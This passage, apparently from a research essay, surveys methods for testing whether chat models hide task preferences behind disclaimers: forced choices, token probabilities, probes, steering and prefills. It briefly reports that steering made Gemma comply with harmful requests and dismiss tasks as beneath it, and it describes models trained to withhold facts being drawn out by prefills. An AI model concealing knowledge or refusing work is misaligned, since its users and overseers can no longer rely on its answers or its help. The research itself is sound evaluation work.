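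The preference doesn't have to be very weak. Suppose α is 5, which is about what GPT-4o's score on identical portfolios would imply. With a utility gap of 2, a chatbot would pick the poem 99.9% of the time when it came first and about 5% of the time when it came second. Asked ten times in each order, it would often answer "A" all twenty times. If the equation is right, the same chatbot would pick the poem 88% of the time without position bias.

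Won and colleagues found models whose even splits don't seem to have come from indifference. They asked each of nine models about each dilemma 20 times in each order, and called a model position-locked on a dilemma if its most common letter stayed the same when the options swapped places. DeepSeek V4 Flash, run with a tight output limit, was locked on all 18 dilemmas. Counted by content instead of letter, its choices split about 53 to 47 on average, which looks almost perfectly neutral.

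When the researchers reran DeepSeek and let it reason before answering, it was locked on only four dilemmas, and the average split rose to about 82 to 18. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 11 locked dilemmas to seven when they stopped using Anthropic's command-line program, and to four when they also turned reasoning on. The same model could look neutral or committed depending on how they connected to it.

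Reasoning might create a preference that was not there before, and Won and colleagues don't claim that it reveals a model's true values. But their results show that an even split between two options can have a cause other than indifference. Reporting the share of locked pairs next to the average addresses this problem. In this design, a model that answered at random would give the same most common letter in both orders for about 34% of dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on nine of the 18, too close to that level to count as evidence of a lock.

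The same check works on a model that names an option but says it picked at random. Marcuzzi and colleagues looked at forced choices between two people where the model made this claim. The model mostly chose the same person after the options had swapped places, so its claim of randomness was also a kind of disclaimer.

### What a forced answer says about other situations

A common objection to forced choices is that they may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. A person who finds both options absurd will still tick a box if they have to, and the answer may have no connection to anything they would do. Forced choices also leave out context that a model has in real use, such as a long conversation, a user with goals and often a system prompt. Any of these could affect its behavior more than the preference it shows in a two-line question.

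Mazeika and colleagues addressed part of this by changing the setting. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long records of software engineering work. The utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and found that more capable models more often named the option with the highest utility.

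This is good evidence that the rankings are not a product of one prompt. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model that names a painting is still answering a hypothetical question. The lead author replied that people also behave differently online and in person, yet we would worry about someone who said they hated people from a certain country even if they had never harmed anyone. That is a reason to study stated choices, but we can't assume that actions will match them without a test where the model has to carry out what it chooses.

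There is also a dispute about how the models interpreted the question. They were asked whether they would prefer that 600 people from one group or 500 from another be saved from a terminal illness. They might have been judging which piece of news was better to hear rather than deciding whom to save. A critic repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using a prompt that also said the other group would die, and the preferences between religions and between nationalities became much weaker.

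The lead author replied that the new prompt described different states of the world, so the utilities did not have to be the same. The author also accepted that the models have no single set of utilities that applies everywhere, and reported that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to equality. A model's denial that it values one group above another is harder to dismiss if the inequality shrinks when the choice is clear or the model reasons first. Such changes may affect the order of a ranking less than the size of the gaps.

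The format of the answer can have a similar effect. In another experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs from a list of 12 tasks, which ranged from writing a short poem to planning sabotage at nuclear power plants and included doing nothing. In one version, the models could answer in their own words, and in the other, they had to fill in a structured form that allowed only the two options. The models didn't have to do the tasks they chose.

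A Bradley–Terry fit, with the utility of doing nothing set to zero, put the same tasks above and below zero in both formats and for both models. But the ratings often differed considerably in size between the formats, partly because the models frequently refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could answer freely. These refusals left little data about those tasks.

Some of the difference between formats may be less serious than it seems. Bradley–Terry utilities depend on how consistent the choices are as well as on their direction, so a format that made the answers less noisy would widen every gap without changing the order. A researcher should therefore first compare the order of the tasks across formats. There may well be a single ranking for the disclaimer to hide if the poem beats the list in both formats, even by different margins, but not if it wins in free text and loses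 in the structured form.

### Consistent choices between arbitrary words

Models can also choose consistently when there is little reason to prefer either option. In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, a technical report from the company Crow Tech, Alonso (2026) asked 42 models to choose between two ordinary words, such as "river" and "forest", and reply with only that word. Each of the 30 pairs appeared in both orders, with and without a short sentence before the question. The models gave 48,316 usable answers.

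The models picked the first word 60.4% of the time overall and 67.5% of the time without the extra sentence. Some models chose mostly by position, and a small model from Liquid AI picked the first word 82.4% of the time. But the models kept many of their word preferences when the order changed. With no extra sentence, they chose "sweet" over "bitter" in 90.6% of trials, "smooth" over "rough" in 88.3% and "quiet" over "loud" in 87.1%.

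A few words before the question could overturn an apparently firm preference, even one with a 90.6% share. When the question followed a sentence about black coffee, the share for "bitter" rose from 10.1% to 99.8%. A sentence about a bakery display cut the share for "sweet" from 90.3% to 38.3%, though it might have been expected to raise it. The models may have been choosing whichever word seemed to fit best with the text so far. Alonso checked whether they favoured more common words and found that frequency explained only about 5% of the variation between pairs.

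The report's evidence is limited because it has only ten answers per model for each version of a question, and some models' answers came from servers run by different companies. Blumer and colleagues found similar effects in a more careful study. They gave five models 200 pairs each of numbers, first names and fictional cities, in both orders and all 50 wordings, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per model for each kind of item.

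The larger number won between 70% and 79% of the time, depending on the model. Names popular among babies born in 2020 beat less popular ones in 65% to 75% of comparisons. To see what chance would produce, Blumer and colleagues also generated random rankings and checked them for the same patterns. In three of these, the larger number won 41%, 48% and 55% of the time. Position also affected some models more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time, while GPT-5 mini chose it 51% of the time.

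These results expose a weakness in the tests for cycles and unseen pairs, which a model can pass by following a simple rule. A model that always picked the larger number would never produce a cycle, and its ranking would predict every new pair. It would have a preference in the thin sense that it chooses consistently, but nobody would say it cares about large numbers. The chatbot's ranking of tasks could likewise come from a rule such as picking the longer or more pleasant-sounding description.

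One way to check whether the chatbot is choosing by the sound of a phrase is to reword the task descriptions. If it still picks the poem when "write a poem" becomes "produce twelve lines of verse" and "alphabetize a list" becomes "put these lovely words in order", the sound is an unlikely explanation. Another check is to ask the chatbot, in separate conversations, which task most people would prefer. If it ranks the tasks the same way for other people as for itself, its forced choices may only reflect what it has learned about other people.

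Some seemingly arbitrary choices, though, may reflect a preference rather than an accident of wording. When Betley and colleagues asked models for random picks between leisure activities, GPT-5.5's picks correlated at 0.82 with its own ratings of the activities. A preference that appears both in ratings and in picks meant to be random is harder to attribute to wording. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, at maximum reasoning, were the only models tested whose picks showed no such lean.

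### What would count as a hidden ranking

If the chatbot ranks the poem above the list despite its disclaimer, the poem should win in both orders, or at least have a clearly positive utility gap after correcting for position. It should also win in nearly all wordings and in both free and structured answers. If it wins in four wordings and loses badly in the fifth, the researcher should read the fifth closely, since that wording may have changed the question.

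The ten tasks together should produce few cycles in which all three choices are clear wins, and the fitted utilities should predict pairs that the researcher set aside. There is no standard pass mark for the predictions. GPT-4o's 92% is not a fair benchmark, because it came from a list that included disasters and large sums of money, and ten harmless tasks will contain more close calls. A fairer standard is that the utilities predict these pairs better than simple rules do, such as always picking the first option or the longer description.

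The gap between the poem and the list should also be much larger than the gaps in the placebo pairs. The test needs many placebo pairs, because the preference for "sweet" shows that a model can strongly prefer one option in a pair that looks arbitrary. A gap of 2.05 between the poem and the list stands out if the chatbot's gaps between equally ordinary lists are mostly below 0.4, but not if they are often around 2, however consistent the answers are.

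A chatbot can pass these checks for some pairs and fail them for others. It might reliably choose the poem over the list, and the list over a page of arithmetic, but have no stable choice between a poem and a short story. If it says "I have no preference" about both the poem and the list and the poem and the story, the disclaimer is wrong for the first pair but may well be right for the second. The researcher should therefore report the gap and its margin of error for each pair that drew a disclaimer, along with the ranking's overall accuracy.

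## Reading token probabilities and activations beneath a disclaimer

In a forced choice, the researcher tells the model that it has to pick. A researcher with access to the model's token probabilities can compare the options without that instruction. Suppose the poem is labelled A and the list B, and the chatbot's most likely reply begins "As an AI, I don't have preferences". The tokens "A" and "B" still have some probability at the start of the reply, even though the chatbot would almost never write them. If the poem's label is usually more likely than the list's, the chatbot may lean towards the poem.

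### Comparing two unlikely labels

The raw probabilities are hard to interpret because the disclaimer takes up most of the total. Renormalising leaves the disclaimer out:

P(A | A or B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

The result is the probability that the reply starts with "A" if it has to start with one of the two labels. The table applies the formula to an invented case.

| | P(A) | P(B) | Any other token | Poem's share | Poem's log-odds |
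|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem labelled A | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Poem labelled B | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.985 | 33% | −0.69 |

Someone who tested only the first arrangement would report an 80% preference for the poem. The two log-odds average 0.35, which converts back to a preference of about 59%. Half the difference between them, 1.04, measures the bias towards the label A, which is about three times as strong as the lean towards the poem.

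The researcher can read these probabilities directly from the model, so there is no need to repeat the same prompt hundreds of times. But a small change in the wording might still move the 59% to 45% or 70%. To find out whether a log-odds lean of 0.35 means anything, the researcher has to compare it with the spread across wordings and with the leans in placebo pairs. Rounding in the 16-bit number format that many models use can also shift the log-odds by about 0.1.

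The label A causes another problem because it is also a word. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". Suppose 0.008 of the probability of "A" in each row of the table belongs to replies such as "A choice like that is up to you". Without that 0.008, the poem's share would be 57% in the first row and 71% in the second, and the average would be 65% instead of 59%. Swapping the labels doesn't fully correct for this, so letters that aren't words, such as K and T, are safer.

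### What a ratio between unlikely tokens can show

In the invented case, the two labels together have 1.5% of the probability. In a real chat model they may have far less, because post-training tends to concentrate probability on one opening. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that when the chat version of Gemma 4 31B answered maths problems, its most likely first token had a probability of 99.5% and its twentieth most likely had about 0.00003%. The base model's probability was spread much more widely.

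The ratio between two such small probabilities can still be informative. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, examined software that asks a model whether its own answer is correct and reads the probability of "True". On trivia questions, three Qwen3 models were about to write an option label instead, and "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 0.000005%. The raw probability of "True" did slightly worse than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. But as a share of the combined probability of "True" and "False", it was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time.

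The same calculation failed in another test. Guo and colleagues' prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, given only a short note about the passage. The model had to choose from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The Qwen3 models nearly always began by answering the quoted question, so the five numbers had almost no probability. Renormalising still produced a forecast every time, but these forecasts predicted the reader's success no better than chance (49% versus 50%).

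The ratio may have failed here because the models were about to do a different task, whereas in the trivia test they were about to answer the same question with a different label. This can't be the whole explanation, since the True-or-False ratio also beat chance (66%) on a set of exam questions where the models were usually about to answer the exam question itself. A disclaimer is in between, because it responds to the question about the poem and the list without answering it.

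Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the total probability of the permitted answers, which they call the option mass. A low option mass is a warning, but the mass was low both where the ratio worked and where it failed. Only checking the scores against known results could tell the two cases apart.

There is no known right answer for the poem and the list, so the researcher can also test pairs on which the chatbot's forced choices are already clear, such as a poem and ten thousand lines to alphabetize. If the ratio beneath the disclaimer agrees with those choices, the researcher can put some trust in it on closer pairs. If it is near 50% even for the clear pairs, it doesn't track the chatbot's choices, and a 50% reading for the poem and the list would not be evidence of indifference.

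Some evidence suggests that option probabilities contain information that a model's statements about itself leave out. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four chat models answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning first and then state their confidence. The probabilities of the option letters separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did, but the stated confidence better predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer or withdraw it. These models were actually writing a letter, however, so the result provides little evidence about the probabilities of letters that a model was never going to write.

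The option mass can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) found that models gave usable answers 71.9% of the time when asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes, and 92.3% of the time in a qualitative format. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a choice about its own autonomy 89% of the time when the risky option came first, but 1% of the time when the safe option came first. If the chatbot's disclaimers were that sensitive to order, averaging the two log-odds would combine an ordinary choice with a ratio between two very unlikely tokens, so it is worth reporting the option mass for each order separately.

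For the Opus refusals, a safety filter returned only codes, with no reason given. Token probabilities can help explain only disclaimers that the model itself writes.

### Whether the first token matches the written answer

Researchers had long used first-token probabilities to score models on exams and opinion surveys. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with the models' written answers. They gave six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 survey questions about public issues, with the options in ten different orders. For each reply, they checked whether the option whose label had the highest first-token probability was the one chosen in the text.

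The mismatch rate fell from 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused a large share of the mismatches, and the smallest model refused 51.4% of the time. A refusal usually begins with a word like "I", but ranking the labels by probability still selects one of them. The survey included "Refused" as a labelled option, but this didn't solve the problem because a model can decline in prose without giving that label a high probability. Telling the models to start with a single letter generally reduced both refusals and mismatches.

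A mismatch caused by a refusal isn't necessarily an error in a study of disclaimers, because the researcher is looking for a lean that the reply doesn't mention. A mismatch is more worrying when the first token favours the list and the model then writes that it would choose the poem. *My Answer is C* found many mismatches that had nothing to do with refusals. When the prompt included a sample answer, "C", the first token of the largest Llama 2 model favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were much more evenly spread. Before trusting the first-token reading beneath a disclaimer, a researcher should therefore check that it matches the written choice in conversations where the chatbot does choose.

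The follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), gave four models exam questions and found mismatch rates from 10.2% for a Mistral model to 56.8% for Gemma 7B. Shuffling the options changed the written answers less often than the first-token answers in every model except Mistral, where there was no difference. Some of the mismatch arose because Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:" and Llama 2 began with a space. Reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2 helped slightly, but the written answers remained more consistent.

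These models are now very old, but later studies found the same problem in newer ones. Gemma 2 9B scored 33.9% on MMLU when Cappelletti and colleagues read its first token, 70.2% with a stricter instruction, and 72.1% when they supplied the opening words of its answer. The first reading evidently understated the model's ability by a wide margin. In Guo and colleagues' forecasting test, the permitted answers typically had less than half of the probability in all nine models, including Qwen3 32B. None of this work covers the leading commercial models of 2026, so we don't know how large the mismatch is in those.

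### Scoring whole answers

Instead of comparing labels, a researcher can compare complete sentences, such as "I'd choose the poem" and "I'd choose the list". The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. Longer answers tend to be less probable because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The two sentences should therefore differ only in the name of the task. Their shared opening then cancels out of the ratio, which depends only on how likely "poem" and "list" are after "I'd choose the". In effect, the researcher has started the answer for the model, so, as with a prefill, the supplied words may create the choice.

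Comparing the probabilities of whole answers avoids label bias but introduces a bias from wording. "List" may be more common than "poem" in that position, and changing the order of the options doesn't correct for this because each word stays with its task. Two possible controls are to measure the same ratio in a sentence about somebody else's choice and to describe the tasks in several ways.

The same formula can estimate how likely the model is to disclaim. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals, including "I am an AI language model". No phrase on such a list should be the beginning of another, because the sum would then count some replies twice. The list will also miss unusual wordings. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used only the probability of "I can't", which accounted for about 88% of the refusals by a small Llama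 model. Even so, a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher on this measure than a randomly chosen answered one only 76% of the time.

Token probabilities can show whether a chatbot becomes more likely to disclaim a preference as the options get closer in value, as it should if indecision causes the disclaimers. Counting written replies would miss this change if the chatbot disclaims about 99 times in 100 whatever the options are.

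For models that do answer, letting them write and then classifying the text is usually the better method. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models, using 32 million simulated responses. They checked whether each method gave the same answer when they reversed the options or replaced the option text with letters. In the largest models, agreement (kappa) was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.76 for classified free text. Blocking every token except the options, which amounts to renormalising, raised the first-token figure to 0.53 in these models but lowered agreement in the smaller ones.

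Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities, but they tested models on predicting how particular people would answer, not on the models' own choices. Classifying a model's written replies, the more reliable method, leaves nothing to rank if every reply is a disclaimer. Token probabilities are most useful in that case, and researchers should compare the two methods on questions the model does answer. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, supports both.

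### Reasoning models and access to probabilities

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. The usual approach is to read the labels after the reasoning ends, but by then the text may already include a sentence like "I'll go with the poem". The label's probability then mostly shows whether the model follows its own conclusion. To find out how often it reaches that conclusion, a researcher has to average over possible pieces of reasoning, r:

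P(poem) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(poem | r)

Suppose the chatbot's reasoning favours the poem in 70 runs out of 100 and the list in 30, and the matching label gets a probability of 99.9% each time. A single run would suggest near-certainty, although the overall preference for the poem is only 70%. Sampling the reasoning many times reveals the difference, but avoiding that repetition was the main advantage of reading probabilities.

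Research on questions with correct answers supports this concern. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and measured how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. Token probability was the best measure of confidence in 13 of 16 settings when the models answered without reasoning, but agreement between repeated answers was best in 13 of 16 when they used reasoning. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) also found that confidence based on token probabilities became less accurate as the reasoning went on.

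If the reasoning ends with a decision to disclaim rather than choose, the ratio between the labels' probabilities is even harder to interpret, because both probabilities are conditioned on that decision. Where reasoning can be turned off, the researcher should also take readings without it and report both sets.

The other obstacle is that commercial providers restrict access to token probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model can read for every token. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting, and the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them from both models with reasoning turned off, but not when also requiring structured output. Google's Gemini did not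 provide them through its OpenAI-compatible interface, according to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*.

Ahnert and colleagues note that even when OpenAI provides log-probabilities, it returns only the 20 most likely tokens. Labels with probabilities of 1.2% and 0.3% would probably be among them, but labels as unlikely as those in Guo and colleagues' tests would not. If only one label appears, the researcher can calculate a minimum ratio between the two probabilities, because the missing label must be less likely than the twentieth token. If neither appears, the researcher can't compare them.

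### Predicting choices from activations

Open-weight models also allow researchers to study activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A model has dozens of layers, and after each layer every token has a list of several thousand activations. A linear probe turns one such list into a single score:

score = w · x + b

The probe multiplies each activation in x by its weight in w, then adds up the results and a constant, b, to get a score. A researcher chooses w and b so that the scores match something already known about a sample of texts, then tests the probe on new texts. Because the calculation is so simple, accurate scores on the new texts suggest that the information was already present in the activations in an accessible form.

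In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for preferences between tasks. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included ordinary user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues converted the choices into a utility for each task, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done. They then showed the model each task by itself and recorded its activations at the marker that ends the user's message. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it.

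This design is promising for studying disclaimers because the probe reads the model's internal response to a task before the model has written anything. The model would see "Write a poem" in one conversation and "Alphabetize this list" in another. Neither prompt mentions preferences, so neither gives the model a reason to disclaim having any.

On tasks that the probe had not seen, its scores correlated with Gemma's utilities at about 0.87 and with Qwen's at 0.94. When Gilg and colleagues trained the probe without a whole topic, such as coding, and then tested it on that topic, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

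A probe could predict a model's choices without detecting anything like a preference. If a model reliably avoids harmful requests, for example, a probe that detects harmful content will predict many of its choices. To test for this, Gilg and colleagues fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers representing its content. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted choices better than the encoder probe did, and the gap grew on an unfamiliar topic. The encoder is only a partial control, since its numbers may also reflect how desirable a task sounds.

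Gilg and colleagues found more convincing evidence by changing the preference while keeping the task fixed. They gave each model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about the character's interests, from fascination with a subject to boredom with it. Of 50 tasks, the one matching the changed sentence ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. The probe must therefore respond to more than the task's content.

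### Steering the choice

A probe may predict choices from activations that play no part in making them. Gilg and colleagues tested this by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. They scaled the probe's weights, then added them to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted them from the activations for the other. Across 150 pairs in both orders, Gemma chose the task with the added weights about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. Steering with a random direction of the same size had no effect.

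This is strong evidence that activations along this direction can control Gemma's choices, but weaker evidence that they normally do, because steering can push a model into states it would not reach by itself. Gilg and colleagues also chose the final range of steering strengths after looking at the results. The same method produced no comparable swing in Qwen, even though the probe had predicted Qwen's choices better.

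Steering also changed much more than the choice of task. At high strength, it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. In open conversation, Gemma began to state preferences and turn down work as beneath it. If steering made the chatbot say that it loves poetry, that would not show that its original disclaimer was false, because steering might have created the preference.

When both tasks were harmless, steering one to be less attractive could fully control the choice, but steering one to be more attractive had only a small effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already valued most harmless tasks highly. If so, two ordinary tasks like the poem and the list may be close together on the probe's scale, and a correlation of 0.87 over the whole pool is weak evidence that the probe can tell them apart. The researcher would need to measure the probe's accuracy on pairs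 of harmless tasks alone.

### Probing models that decline to answer

Gilg and colleagues did not study disclaimers, but an earlier experiment did use probes on models that decline to choose. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, asked 13 models which of two words was more positive. They trained probes on harmless pairs of emotions, actions and numbers, and then applied the same probes to countries, religions and political views, which chat models such as Mistral 7B would not compare. The probe used a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

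logit P(X over Y) = θ · (h_X − h_Y)

The activations for the two words are h_X and h_Y, and θ is the list of weights. The product θ · h_X has the same role as the utility of X in the Bradley–Terry equation for forced choices.

The probes ranked European countries above African ones in 65.6% of comparisons on Mistral 7B, and left-wing views above right-wing ones in 59.6%. Across the 13 models, the average departure from an even split ranged from 4.0 to 12.8 percentage points. Removing the safety training made little difference. The average departure was 7.8 points for one chat model and 8.6 for an uncensored version of it.

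Tang and colleagues conclude that post-training can teach a model to decline without removing the bias from its activations. That is plausible, but the probe measures which words the model associates with positive things, not which it would choose. GPT-J, an older model without chat training, had an average departure of 9.2 points, so the associations could come from pretraining text, whether or not they influence the model's behavior. The experiment would provide better evidence about hidden preferences if it had also forced the models to choose and compared those choices with the probe's predictions.

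### What a probe inherits from its training choices

A probe trained on a chatbot's choices also learns any bias in them. If the chatbot tends to pick the longer description, its utilities will favour long descriptions, and an accurate probe will too. High accuracy on unseen tasks doesn't rule this out, because the same bias affects the test. Gilg and colleagues assigned the order of each pair at random, which stops position bias from systematically favouring any task but can't remove a bias towards features of the description itself, such as its length.

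A successful probe may imply very little. When Tang and colleagues tested pairs of numbers, their probes' accuracy at identifying the "more positive" number, averaged over the layers, ranged from 73% to 94% across models. Probes therefore need the same checks for arbitrary rules as forced choices do, such as rewording the tasks and scoring placebo pairs.

Another limitation, more important for indecision, is that a linear probe gives every task a single number, so it can rank two tasks as higher, lower or equal, but never as incomparable. A small gap between the poem and the list could mean indifference, incomparability or a preference too weak for the probe to detect. Instability is easier to notice, because a probe trained on choices that followed no pattern would fail on unseen tasks.

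### Which persona's preferences the probe reads

Preferences also depend on which persona the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty, and measured each one's choices separately. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's. A probe trained only on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's utilities, with a correlation of 0.24. If the probe had tracked only the assistant's preferences, that correlation would have been negative.

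Steering also worked on the six personas. Adding the assistant's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other moved their choices from about 5% to about 95% on average. This suggests that the personas share part of the mechanism by which Gemma represents preferences, even though they prefer different things.

But the sharing is incomplete. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one of the six personas and applied it to another, its scores correlated on average at 0.43 with the second persona's preferences and 0.67 with the first's. A probe's scores can therefore reflect the preferences of the persona it was trained on even when the model is playing a different one.

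The default assistant is the persona that says it has no preferences, so a researcher testing that disclaimer should fit the probe to the assistant's choices and read it while the assistant is active. Asking the chatbot to play a poet might avoid the disclaimer, but the probe would then largely measure the poet's preferences. Small changes to the assistant prompt seem safer. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" left Gemma's utilities almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.975 between the utilities with and without it.

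Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that the model they studied has one set of preferences underlying all its personas. If the same agent were behind every persona, the probes' errors might lean towards that agent's preferences. The errors resembled the assistant's preferences about as much as those of several other personas. There may be no deeper preference for the disclaimer to misreport, although an experiment with seven personas in one model can't rule it out.

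A probe can fail more seriously when training changes the model's persona. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist and fitted a new probe to its choices. The assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. Transfer worked better on a small Llama model, where the assistant's probe predicted the choices of 11 trained characters better than the assistant's own utilities did. A low probe score after further training could therefore mean either that the preference is gone or that the probe no longer detects it.

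## Starting the model's answer for it

When a model responds with a disclaimer, a researcher who compares the probabilities of the two option labels is comparing words the model was very unlikely to write. The researcher can make the labels likely by writing the first words of the answer, which are called a prefill. The model receives the user's question, the marker that opens its own turn, and a prefill such as "Of the two, I'd choose the", and it has to continue from there.

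A trained disclaimer usually comes at the start of a reply. If the reply already begins "Of the two, I'd choose the", the words "As an AI" no longer fit, and "poem" and "list" become likely continuations. The two options might together have 1.5% of the probability without this opening and 95% with it. This method leaves the user's question unchanged, whereas a forced choice adds an instruction to pick, which the model may treat as a request to play along.

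Prefills can work well when there is a right answer. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to withhold a fact, and methods based on prefills revealed it more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models whose developers had trained them to avoid political topics. The models stated more true facts with prefills than without them, but they still stated falsehoods, and for one model the number of falsehoods also rose.

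Those researchers could check the answers against known facts, but nobody has a list of what the chatbot prefers. Only controls can show whether an opening revealed a choice that was already there or created it.

### Neutral and leading openings

A neutral opening commits the model to choosing but doesn't favour either option. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* includes a multiple-choice example that supplies the text "The answer is (", so the model only has to add a letter.

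A leading opening names one of the options or makes it a more natural continuation than the others. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, includes such an opening for a question about Claude's favourite colour. The supplied answer begins with a disclaimer, then picks green and breaks off at "because", leaving Claude to explain the choice. This is a sensible way for a developer to control an answer, but it would be useless as a test of preference because Claude would almost always end up defending green.

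An opening can favour one task without naming it. People write about enjoying poems far more often than about enjoying alphabetized lists, so a model with no preference could still complete "I'd most enjoy the" with "poem". "I'll get through the" might favour the list for the same reason. Giving the tasks letters and ending the opening at "I choose option" removes most of this problem, although the researcher then has to swap the letters to correct for label bias.

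A neutral opening can also include the disclaimer, as in "I don't have preferences, but I'd choose the". If the model picks the poem as often after this as after "I'd choose the", the disclaimer has little effect on its choice. If it now picks the poem only 50% of the time, its lean toward the poem may depend on writing as a character who has preferences, and the default assistant may not be that character.

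### Running the test on the poem and the list

The researcher asks the original question, with no instruction to pick, and starts the model's answer with one of perhaps five neutral openings that differ in length and tone. Running each opening 40 times in each order of the options gives 400 answers. If the researcher has access to token probabilities, a single reading of them can replace each set of 40 runs.

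The opening should end right before the task's name or letter. If it ends earlier, at "Thinking about it, I'd", the model can continue with "say that I don't have preferences". It is worth recording how often the model returns to the disclaimer, but those answers don't help to rank the tasks.

The tester then uses the same openings with placebo pairs. Finally, the tester uses leading openings, in matched pairs that differ only in the task they favour, such as "The poem has some appeal, so I'd choose the" and "The list has some appeal, so I'd choose the". These should be mild, because a strong enough opening will determine any model's answer.

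The table shows invented results for three chatbots, averaged over both orders. The placebo column gives the winning option's average share in pairs of equally ordinary lists.

| | Poem's share, neutral openings | Lowest and highest wording | Opening leans to the poem | Opening leans to the list | Winner's share, placebo pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable choice | 88% | 83% to 92% | 98% | 55% | 54% |
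| Choice created by the opening | 71% | 38% to 94% | 97% | 4% | 74% |
| Indecision | 51% | 46% to 55% | 96% | 5% | 53% |

The first chatbot picks the poem more often than not in every wording, though only slightly when the opening favours the list. The second has no settled choice, and the opening supplies one. It appears to prefer the poem, and a researcher who used only the 94% wording would report a strong preference, but another wording reverses the result, and its choices are just as lopsided in placebo pairs. The third has no settled choice either, and splits evenly until an opening gives it a reason to pick.

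The researcher can also use the matched openings to estimate the preference without their influence. As with position bias, this means converting the two shares to logits and averaging them. For the first chatbot, 98% and 55% become 3.89 and 0.20, which average 2.05, or an 89% share for the poem. For the second, the average is 0.15, or 54%, although its neutral openings gave 71%. The calculation assumes that the two openings shift the logit by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the researcher should ideally use several matched pairs and check whether their estimates agree.

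### When a model goes against its opening

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the text in their own turn argues against their usual choice. They used 1,527 low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and left out politics, ethics and anything with a factual answer. They reworded each question seven ways, always pressing for a choice with a phrase such as "If you had to choose". They kept a question for a model only if the model picked the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 652 questions and DeepSeek V3 on 346.

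They then inserted text that argued for or against the usual choice. This was either a piece of reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, the first 25 or so words of the answer, or a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for one final choice. They counted a model as resisting if its final position didn't match the inserted text. This included hedging away from the text, so a model could resist without returning to the usual choice.

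Opus 4.5 moved away from reasoning that opposed its usual choice in 48.6% of cases. Across eight models and all three kinds of insertion, the odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when the text opposed the usual choice as when it supported it. Odds ratios can make differences in rates look larger than they are. If a model resisted supportive text 3% of the time, a ratio of 6.5 would mean it resisted opposing text about 17% of the time, and a ratio of 32.4 would mean 50%.

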